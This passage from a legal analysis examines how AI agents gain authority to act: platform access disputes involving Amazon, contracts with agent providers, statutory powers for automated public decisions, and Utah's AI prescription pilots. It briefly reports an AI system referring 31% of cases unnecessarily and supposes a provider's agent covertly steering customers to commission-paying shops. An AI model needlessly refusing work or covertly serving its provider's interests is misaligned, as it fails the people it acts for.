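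The paper's simulations favour this arrangement, but they use assumed values and do not estimate what would happen at Amazon or anywhere else. Certification would also work only if someone could test agents reliably at a reasonable cost. The paper's most persuasive claim is that one rule will not suit every platform. A shopping agent mostly handles its user's own information, but an agent inside a messaging account, as in a dispute between the Chinese app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, reads other people's messages without their consent.

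### The platforms' reasons

Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. According to Constantin, its specific objections to Muse are that it does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had already said that passwords and payment methods go into secure storage, where Muse cannot see them.

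Some of these reasons are stronger than others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* accepts fraud prevention, other people's privacy and server costs as grounds for a restriction, provided that the platform can point to a concrete risk and chooses the least restrictive remedy. It cites reports from platforms that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. A cap on requests would deal with that without excluding agents. The paper is sceptical of restrictions meant to protect advertising revenue, since the law already lets people use ad blockers, and it rejects those meant to shield a platform's own agent from competition. Wu points out that Amazon has such an agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers.

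The Ninth Circuit was also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might spoil the shopping experience by not choosing the best price or delivery method, but the panel found this harm rather abstract. It was also unsure how far users would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Of the security risks that Amazon's expert described, only one involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Better evidence might come out later in the case.

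The two sides come closest to agreement on identification, but they still conflict. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* agrees with Amazon that agents should identify themselves, because a platform cannot honour a user's delegation if it cannot tell the user's agent from a scraper. But the signal Amazon wanted from Comet would also have let Amazon block Comet. If agents must identify themselves and platforms can refuse them without good cause, developers have a reason to hide their agents. The paper would also require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, since users who aren't told about a block may blame the agent.

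### A presumption of authorisation

Wu's proposal covers only the hacking statute and would apply whether the agent runs on the user's computer or the provider's. This matters because the Ninth Circuit relied on Comet's design. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer, so a court might find that OpenAI, rather than the user, enters the sites the agent visits. Wu thinks the machine's location is a poor reason to treat one shopping errand as lawful and another as a possible crime.

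Under Wu's presumption, a provider whose agent carries out a user's instructions inherits the user's authorisation. The platform can rebut this by showing that the provider used the session for its own purpose. This follows the ordinary rule that delegated authority extends only as far as its purpose. The presumption would protect completing a purchase the customer requested, but not using the customer's login to build a price database. *Power Ventures* might have the same outcome under this test, since the messages in that case promoted Power's own business.

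A platform usually cannot see what the user asked for, which makes the presumption hard to rebut. Wu replies that the platform can examine the agent's requests when they reach its servers, and that a lawsuit can reveal the rest. That should expose a provider that copies thousands of pages, but is less likely to expose one that quietly steers each customer towards a shop that pays it commission.

The presumption would give users less than the July papers propose. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the hacking laws, called the August ruling "a win for user control". Wu's rule would extend that protection to more kinds of agent, but the platform could still block the agent, close the account or sue for breach of contract. Some companies have begun to offer agents access. Wu mentions Shopify, whose "Agentic Storefronts" let agents search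 for products and complete a purchase on Shopify's own systems.

### Clauses for a contractual grant

A company that uses an outside provider's agent should not rely on the provider's standard terms to define the agent's authority. The contract between them should settle the following:

1. The person or company for whom the agent acts, and whether the provider is that party's legal agent or only supplies a tool.
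2. The acts that the agent may perform, described by their legal effect, and any that it may not.
3. The limit on each commitment, counting renewals and related orders together.
4. The accounts and platforms that the agent may use.
5. Whether the agent may accept a seller's terms, including arbitration clauses and automatic renewals.
6. The events that require it to stop and ask.
7. Whether it may use other agents or hire people.
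8. What the provider may do with the login and the data, and whether it may take commission from sellers.
9. The records that the provider must keep and the user's right to see them.
10. The date on which the grant ends, how the user can revoke it sooner, and how quickly the provider must then cancel access.
11. Who bears the loss if the agent goes outside the grant.

The furniture maker's grant might read: "The agent may buy fittings and finishes for the company, up to £3,000 for each purchase, counting all orders for the same need as one purchase. It may not accept a term that renews automatically. It must ask the purchasing manager before accepting any price more than 30% above or below the last price paid. This grant ends on 31 December."

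The price condition is a response to *Quoine*. It catches a board mispriced at £14 as well as one mispriced at £140,000, and gives a person the chance to notice the mistake before a contract is formed. The percentage should suit the goods, since a 30% change may be routine for timber but alarming for screws.

The clause on losses needs particular care because the company may have agreed to a different rule in another contract. Some banks' terms, for example, make customers responsible for what an AI agent does with their accounts. The provider's promise to pay does not change what the company owes the bank, and it is worth little if the provider caps its liability at a month's subscription. Sellers will not normally see the contract, so a company that wants them to know the agent's limits has to tell them separately, perhaps through a signed payment mandate.

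The contract also cannot give consent on a platform's behalf. It can, however, require the provider to identify the agent truthfully, obey each platform's published limits and tell the company promptly if a platform objects. It should also forbid the provider from disguising the agent to get past a block, because the company's account is at risk.

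## Authority from statute: decisions by public bodies

A council that refuses someone housing, or a tax office that charges interest, needs a legal power to do so, usually one in a statute, whereas a private company may do anything the law does not forbid. If the public body lacks that power, a court can quash its decision, however sensible it was.

A public body's decision is in one way easier to trace than a company's, because the statute normally identifies who holds the power, such as "the Secretary of State", "the Commissioner" or "an immigration officer". It is harder to tell whether that person may use the power through software. Legislators often choose the holder with care, perhaps because a minister answers to parliament or an inspector has the right training, and the general rule against sub-delegation applies to officials too. If a statute requires the Commissioner to decide and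 an AI agent decides instead, the Commissioner may not have made a decision.

In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers in November 2025, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales advises any public body considering automation to ask first whether it has the legal power to make decisions this way (Sales, 2025). The question may matter little if an official actively decides each case with AI as an aid, but it matters much more if the system decides alone or a human supervises it without taking part in individual cases. Many bodies will soon have to answer it. In a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, which Sales cites, few government bodies used AI widely but 70% were piloting it or planning to.

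### The Carltona principle

Statutes assign many decisions to British ministers, who rarely make them personally. During the Second World War, the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory belonging to Carltona Ltd, a food manufacturer. The power belonged to the Commissioners of Works, but a civil servant had made the decision, and the company objected that none of the Commissioners had considered it. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 1943. It reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform personally, so a responsible official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. This *Carltona* principle is not, strictly speaking, ordinary delegation, because the law treats the official's act as the minister's.

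Much of that reasoning would also apply to software. A department that handles millions of visa or benefit claims needs help even more than the Ministry of Works did, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer system as well as for a clerk. British courts also treat Acts of Parliament as "always speaking", so old words can apply to new technology. A department could also deny that it has delegated anything. If a program is only its user's instrument, as the American Restatement states, the civil servant who runs it makes the decision, and *Carltona* covers that civil servant in the usual way.

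Sales nevertheless warns departments not to assume that *Carltona* extends to automated systems. Legislators often gave no thought to automation when creating a power, so it is hard to infer that they meant to allow it. Delegation can also let the person Parliament chose "shuffle off" responsibility. The same caution applies to statutes that expressly allow delegation. For example, section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 allows an English council to arrange for a committee, an officer or another council to carry out its functions, but does not list software.

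Parliament has also expressly authorised decisions by computer. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows the Secretary of State's decisions to be made by an officer or by a computer for whose operation an officer is responsible. If *Carltona* already covered computers, the reference to them would have been unnecessary. Parliament may only have wanted to remove doubt, so the inference isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that *Carltona* covers computers.

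Another objection concerns discretion, the power to choose between lawful outcomes. An official with discretion must consider each case on its merits and be willing to depart from a general policy. Sales fears that automated systems will apply rigid criteria to everybody, and suggests that it may be unlawful to use one to exercise a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it. He also thinks AI is not yet well suited to evaluative questions, such as whether someone is of good character.

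The worry about rigidity applies more to older, rule-based programs than to current AI models, which can read an unusual letter from an applicant and respond to its contents. Better models weaken this objection but not the one about delegation, because a statute that entrusts a decision to the Secretary of State does not entrust it to whoever would decide best. Sales himself sees advantages in automation, including consistency across more cases than any human could compare.

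*Carltona* is probably a sound basis for letting civil servants use software to calculate, sort and draft. It is a weak basis for letting an AI agent refuse a benefit alone, and being wrong about this could have very serious consequences, because the same defect would affect every decision the agent had made. In theory, judges enforce the law even if doing so would cause chaos. But Sales finds it hard to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy that it expected to cause chaos, and suggests that courts may give a public body time to repair a system that generally works well. Claimants also have little time to find out how an opaque system works, since a claim for judicial review must normally start within three months.

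### A letter that was not a decision

An official may have full authority but not have used it. This was the issue in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which involved no technology more advanced than a template letter.

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, which the Commissioner of Taxation has a statutory power to do. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer authorised to use that power.

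Celantano's note of their telephone call recorded that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. But Pintarich recalled being told that, if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing so that he could show it to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a computer system that produced letters from templates. He did not read the letter before it went out on 8 December. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money relying on the letter and paid on time. The sum was about $318,000 less than the total on his statement. The office later told him the letter had been a mistake, and demanded most of the interest.

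If the letter recorded a decision to cancel the interest, the office had already used its power and could not decide again. All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to cancel interest has two requirements:

1. Someone must reach a conclusion through a mental process.
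2. An outward act must express that conclusion.

The letter met the second requirement but not the first, because Celantano had decided to allow more time for payment and had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he could cancel no more than $75,000. That limit came from an internal policy, and his legal authority had no monetary limit. So he had authority to cancel the whole amount, but nobody had exercised it.

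The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and that people might become less able to rely on official letters, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often. Pintarich's lawyers also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the office could not go back on what it had told him, but the court refused to hear these arguments because they came too late.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had been doing his job, and the letter looked like a decision. Kerr compared it to a letter that an official dictates, gets back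 from the typist with an error and signs without checking. A tax demand from a dog catcher would be different, because nobody could take it for an official decision. Kerr was also concerned about the bank, which had lent money because of the letter.

Kerr's test is fairer to the recipient, and the majority's prediction that such cases would be rare is harder to defend now that software can write the whole letter. But his reasoning depended on an officer who had authority over the case and caused the letter to be sent, so he might not have upheld a decision by an AI agent that no official had authorised to decide.

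The majority's test creates a serious problem for any agency that puts an AI agent in charge of correspondence. Suppose the agent tells a taxpayer that the office has cancelled the interest they owe, but no official has considered the matter. Under *Pintarich* there has been no decision, so the taxpayer still owes it. The same reasoning can help an applicant, because a refusal that no official has considered may leave the application undecided. However, the majority accepted that their test might not suit some legal questions, such as whether a tribunal has something to review. A person who receives an automated refusal should therefore still appeal in time rather than assume the refusal has no effect.

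### Statutes that attribute a program's decision to an official

A legislature can remove most of this uncertainty with a deeming provision, a rule that treats something as having happened whether or not it did. Dozens of Australian federal statutes contain one for computer programs. A well-known example is section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, which dates from 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. The section, reproduced in Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014), lets the Minister arrange for programs to be used, "under the Minister's control", to make any decision that the Minister may or must make under certain migration laws. The Act then treats the program's decision as the Minister's.

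Such a provision gives the Minister a power to automate. It also supplies the decision that was missing in *Pintarich*, since nobody has to prove that a human reached a conclusion. Section 6A of the social security statute, quoted in HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), similarly attributes a program's decisions to the Secretary of the department. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, in AustLII's text, attributes them to the "responsible person" for the arrangement and also provides for substituted decisions.

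The Minister still needs a power to make the decision itself. In 2012 an Australian senator asked what legislation authorised SkillSelect, a program that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The immigration department replied, in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), that one part of the Migration Act let the Minister issue invitations and section 495A let the Minister do so by computer. A complete trace of the program's authority therefore has to include both provisions.

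Australia's Robodebt scheme automated decisions without the underlying power to make them. Between 2016 and 2019, it used automated calculations to claim welfare debts from more than 400,000 people. It often estimated their fortnightly earnings by averaging a year's income, although entitlement depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) recounts that a Royal Commission found the scheme illegal. Section 6A could turn a program's output into the Secretary's decision, but it could not make the scheme lawful, because the Secretary had no more right than anyone else to claim a debt without proper evidence.

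The words "under the Minister's control" may also be hard to apply to AI agents. A department controls a program that applies the department's own published rules. It is less clear that the department controls an agent built on an outside company's model if the company can change the model without telling the department. A department that relies on section 495A should at least use a fixed version of the model, test every update before the agent makes decisions with it, and keep the ability to stop the agent.

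Australian practice is more cautious than section 495A requires. The immigration department told The Koala News (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*) that it had used computer-assisted processing for more than 20 years, including for decisions to grant student visas, but that a human officer always makes a decision to refuse one. This division makes sense because refused applicants may need reasons and a chance to reply, while successful applicants have no reason to complain. But it means that someone other than the applicant has to find any visas the program grants wrongly.

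New deeming provisions are likely to be narrower. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the Australian government's bills. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) for departments requires express legislative authority for any system that makes an administrative decision under legislation. The provision should define which decisions the system may make and identify, by position or title, the person ultimately responsible for them, usually the minister or the head of the agency. Departments must take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a provision that covers discretion or judgment, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". The note is a drafting aid, not official policy, but a department that ignores it can expect questions from the Senate committees that examine bills.

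### Germany's limit and Britain's safeguards

Germany has a general rule instead of separate rules in each statute. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion about what to do once the legal conditions are met. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether they are met, as when an examiner marks an essay.

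Section 35a therefore limits automation but does not authorise it for any particular decision, so an authority needs permission from elsewhere. For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional public broadcasters to issue broadcasting fee notices entirely by automated means, again only where there is no discretion or latitude.

The German rule is easy to apply to a fee that depends on an address and a date. But it excludes most of the work for which an agency would want an AI model, because an ordinary program can make decisions that leave no room for judgment, and can make them more predictably. Officials can still use AI for advice and drafts. Since section 35a is an ordinary statute, a later statute could allow more.

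Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited wholly automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on people, with narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The new articles apply to decisions made with personal data, by companies as well as public bodies.

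Article 22C requires an organisation to tell people about the automated decision, let them make representations, offer human intervention and allow them to contest the result. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the Secretary of State can vary or add to these safeguards by regulation. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* notes that strict limits remain for especially sensitive data.

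Article 22C only adds duties, though a public body could easily mistake the new rules for a power to automate. The new rules removed an obstacle in data protection law but did not alter the statutes that give decisions to ministers, officers and councils. If a statute requires a council officer to decide and an AI agent decides instead, the council does not gain the power to automate by notifying the applicant and offering a human review. The reviewing officer may be able to make a valid decision later, but that will not help an applicant who never asks for a review.

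| Provision | Effect on the power to automate | What the public body must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Section 495A, Migration Act (Australia) | Grants it, and attributes the result to the Minister | The Minister's power to make the decision itself |
| Section 35a, Administrative Procedure Act (Germany) | Limits it | A separate provision that permits automation |
| Article 22C, UK GDPR | Neither grants nor limits it; adds duties | A power to make the decision, and a legal basis for using software to make it |

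### When a human signature is enough

Many public bodies have an official approve each decision, which avoids the question of whether software has the power to make it. This works only if the official actually decides. In 1970 an English court quashed a refusal of permission to dig gravel because the Minister of Housing had, in effect, let the Minister of Agriculture decide by treating his objection as final. The court did so even though the Minister of Housing had the power to decide and had formally used it.

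An official who always accepts an AI agent's recommendation is in the same position. Sales suggests that a decision made with AI assistance could be lawful if the official can show real oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. The time available for each decision is good evidence of this. An official who signs 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm that a form lacks a date of birth, but not to judge whether a family became homeless on purpose.

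The official must also have a good enough reason to trust the recommendation. English law calls this the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 House of Lords case. A newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its selective grammar schools and dropped a government-approved plan to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the Secretary of State doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

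*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies this duty to AI. Huq argues that if a recommendation materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case, and should inquire further the more they rely on the system. Sales takes a similar view and would include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias.

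The duty is not very demanding at present, because the public body decides what inquiries to make and a court intervenes only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts this standard is sufficient and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq would keep the standard, because what a rational official needs to know already depends on the circumstances, and a system's reliability becomes central once the official depends on it. Both approaches would probably lead to the same result for an agency that had never tested its system, but the results could differ for one that had tested it a little, and Craig's approach would protect applicants better in that case.

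A related case shows that courts will not simply accept a supplier's assurances. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its statutory equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The ruling did not rest on *Tameside*, but a public body that knows as little about its AI agent would struggle to meet either duty.

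Before relying on a signature, a public body should be able to show that:

- the official who signs holds the power, directly or through *Carltona*;
- that official can reject the recommendation, and has the time to do so;
- the official sees the evidence and not only a score;
- somebody has tested the system on cases like this one, and the official knows its weak points;
- the official considers relevant facts that the system did not take into account;
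- the official can give the reasons for the decision when making it.

The last item matters because courts distrust reasons given only after a decision is challenged. Sales would allow some flexibility for automated systems, which may not produce reasons when they make a decision, but would have courts look carefully at cases where the responsible official cannot explain the result. An AI agent can write fluent reasons for any outcome, so an explanation in the file is weak evidence that the official thought about the case.

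A token signature can also fail under data protection law. The British rules cover decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", as Wiggin puts it. If an official merely clicks "approve", the decision may still be subject to Article 22C, and the public body will then be in breach if it has not provided the safeguards it requires.

When a system sorts cases, officials see only some of them. The Federal Court of Australia's *iDecide*, a speech by Justice Melissa Perry, describes a border system that analyses travellers' tiny facial movements for signs of lying and refers suspected travellers to a human officer. Letting the other travellers through needs separate authority, because the officer decides only about the suspected ones. Either an official with the power to decide for everyone at once must have decided in advance that travellers who pass may enter, or a statute must allow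 the system to admit them.

The opposite problem occurs in Australian aged care, where a human takes part but cannot decide. An assessor examines the person and enters the findings, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool then determines the level of support. Chaney reports that neither assessors nor reviewers can override it; they can only assess the person again and re-enter the information. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. That finding does not make the decisions void. Their legality depends on whether the legislation gives the decision to a person or makes the program's result binding. In either case, the result's authority cannot come from the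 participation of an assessor who is unable to change it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. News reports often described it as the world's first AI minister, which suggests that Albania had given a ministerial office to software.

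The president's decree only made Rama, the prime minister, responsible for the creation and functioning of the virtual minister, Diella. Any power it conferred went to him, and it did not authorise Diella to award contracts. Whether Diella may choose a winning bid depends on who holds that power under Albania's procurement law. A company that loses a tender should ask which official or authority made the award, as before.

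### Proposals for reform

Australia has made slow progress towards general legislation on automated decisions. The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for them in July 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), the government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced in its *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reported that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service. A code could improve how agencies use their systems, but an agency that lacks the power to automate a decision would still need legislation.

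Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. In a statement on her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she criticised the government for "putting out spot fires one broken system at a time". Her example was the aged-care tool, for which the government had conceded a correction process limited to "clearly incorrect" results. That process should open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes.

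The bill would require agencies to assess risks before they automate, tell people about automated decisions and explain them, and let a human override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register, let the Ombudsman conduct audits, and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, summarises the bill as regulating automation that other laws authorise, without granting any new power to automate. Agencies would therefore still need provisions like section 495A. In the terms of the table above, the bill would limit the power and add duties. The page lists it as before parliament, with no stage recorded after the day Chaney introduced it. Private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support.

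The bill would cover ordinary software as well as AI, which is one of its strengths. Chaney points out that the government's existing policy on responsible AI, last updated in December 2025, does not apply to the rule-based tools used for most automated decisions. Robodebt was one such tool. Under a smaller change that is already law, organisations covered by Australia's privacy principles must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, according to a submission by the Attorney-General's Department.

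In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on guidance about the new Articles. It must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which was expected before the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). Both concern personal data, so neither can settle whether *Carltona* extends to software. That question fits better with the Law Commission of England and Wales, which has a project on automated decisions in the public sector. New Zealand's Law Commission also has a review. A general deeming provision would give agencies a clear answer, but it would also cover powers that legislators had good reason to reserve for people. Australia's practice of authorising software one statute at a time is slower, but it makes parliament consider which decisions a program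 should make.

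## Licensed work: medicine, law, finance and driving

Some private work also requires the state's permission. Suppose a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for ten years asks an AI agent to renew the prescription. The patient can't authorise the agent to do this, because the law reserves prescribing to licensed people and the patient has no prescribing power to pass on.

The law reserves this work for licence holders partly because clients often cannot judge its quality until it is too late, and partly because other people share the risk. Someone who sleeps while software drives their car, for example, also exposes nearby cyclists to a risk they have not agreed to take.

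The law may require a licence for only part of a profession's work. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice for money. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court, and makes it an offence to carry them on without being entitled to. A company can therefore offer a builder an AI agent that explains how to sue a customer, but it needs a licence before the agent can conduct the case.

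A licence comes with terms that a client or employer cannot remove, such as insurance, supervision and a limited scope of practice. An AI agent doing work reserved for licence holders needs authority from the client and must stay within the terms of somebody's licence.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In the United States, only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, as Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment with AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. A renewal is a new authorisation, unlike a refill, which a pharmacist dispenses under an existing one. Renewals take up doctors' time, often unpaid, and patients in rural areas may struggle to see a doctor.

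Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. It used this power for Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, allows Doctronic to use its AI system to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents. In the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice.

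Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners such as apixaban, and excludes controlled substances. The patient must prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system then checks for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It must pass the case to a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts. Doctronic may not transfer its permission to another company without the office's written consent.

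Physicians' involvement decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has been sent, and from then on they review a monthly sample of 5–10%. The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. The office has also removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

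Utah has since approved other pilots. One lets Legion Health renew psychiatric prescriptions, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes its terms. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that another goes further by letting Nolla Health's system issue first prescriptions for acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
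|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals for chronic conditions | Psychiatric renewals | First acne prescriptions |
| Review before issue | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case after issue | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
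| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then 99% | 95%, with no serious adverse events |

Nolla's system is the only one of the three that starts treatments, yet it has a lower threshold than Legion's, probably because its drugs are safer. It may prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and only to adults who are not pregnant or breastfeeding. The missing threshold for Doctronic is harder to justify, because outsiders cannot tell what result would count as a failure.

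### Results of the Doctronic pilot

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

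Out of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven for which the physician wanted something more first, such as a laboratory result. The physician can ask for this before the patient gets the drug in phase one, but would be asking afterwards in phase two.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that at least one of two physicians found the recommendation appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had disputed, so this method can only raise the score above the 91% that the first physician approved. Even 97% would fall short of the threshold that Legion has to meet, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

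The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians' more basic objection is that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently. A renewal request may be a physician's chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. If the system never asks the question that would reveal this, a physician who sees only the system's notes may wrongly agree with it.

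After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits. In its status report, on the page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office also reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when a user deliberately tries to mislead the system. It thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

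### Who answers for a Utah prescription

Doctronic holds no medical licence. Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries the name and licence of a human physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol that physicians have set for the system. In phase one that physician decides each case, but in phase three most patients will get a drug under the name of a physician who has not seen their request.

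The state tells patients in its FAQ that licensed professionals remain responsible and that their licensing standards are "untouched". But in the agreement, the Division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. That physician would face less risk of professional discipline than usual, though an injured patient can still sue because the agreement waives no private remedy.

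It is also uncertain whom the patient could successfully sue. Normally the doctor who signs is responsible. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, so a patient who won a claim would be more likely to be paid.

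The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its protection immediately. The first 12-month term ended in October 2026. Doctronic could ask for an extension, but the office does not have to grant one. A pharmacist or insurer who wants to rely on the permission now should therefore ask for proof that it was extended.

The state's medical licensing board cannot withdraw the permission. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every renewal requires clinical judgment. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that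 physicians were still approving every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. This was a good answer for phase one, but it did not address the board's objection to later phases. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

### The Healthy Technology Act

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That signal is weaker than a waiver because the FDA could change its mind. The physician's name on each prescription probably also helps under federal law, which lets pharmacists dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a licensed practitioner.

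The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would remove the federal obstacle by letting an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe. Legilist's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists two conditions: state law must authorise the system to prescribe the drug in question, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised the system under the rules for medical devices. The bill was still in a House committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*.

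The bill would not license any particular system. Each state would still have to decide whether to let AI prescribe, and Utah's present arrangement might not be enough, because a temporary agreement with one company may not count as a state law authorising its system to prescribe. The bill's two conditions also leave open who would compensate an injured patient. If the system replaced the named physician as prescriber, the patient would lose the most obvious person to sue, so a state that used the bill would need to name someone else.

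### A law firm that answers for its software

England has let a law firm handle litigation through AI without waiving any rules. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and most law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm to provide its legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its system can take a claim from the first letter to the debtor through the small claims process up to trial.

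The firm holds the licence, and the system works under it. Before authorising the firm, the SRA asked how it would check the quality of the work, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with facts the system invented. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and it may not propose case law, an area where language models had a poor record. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other firms.

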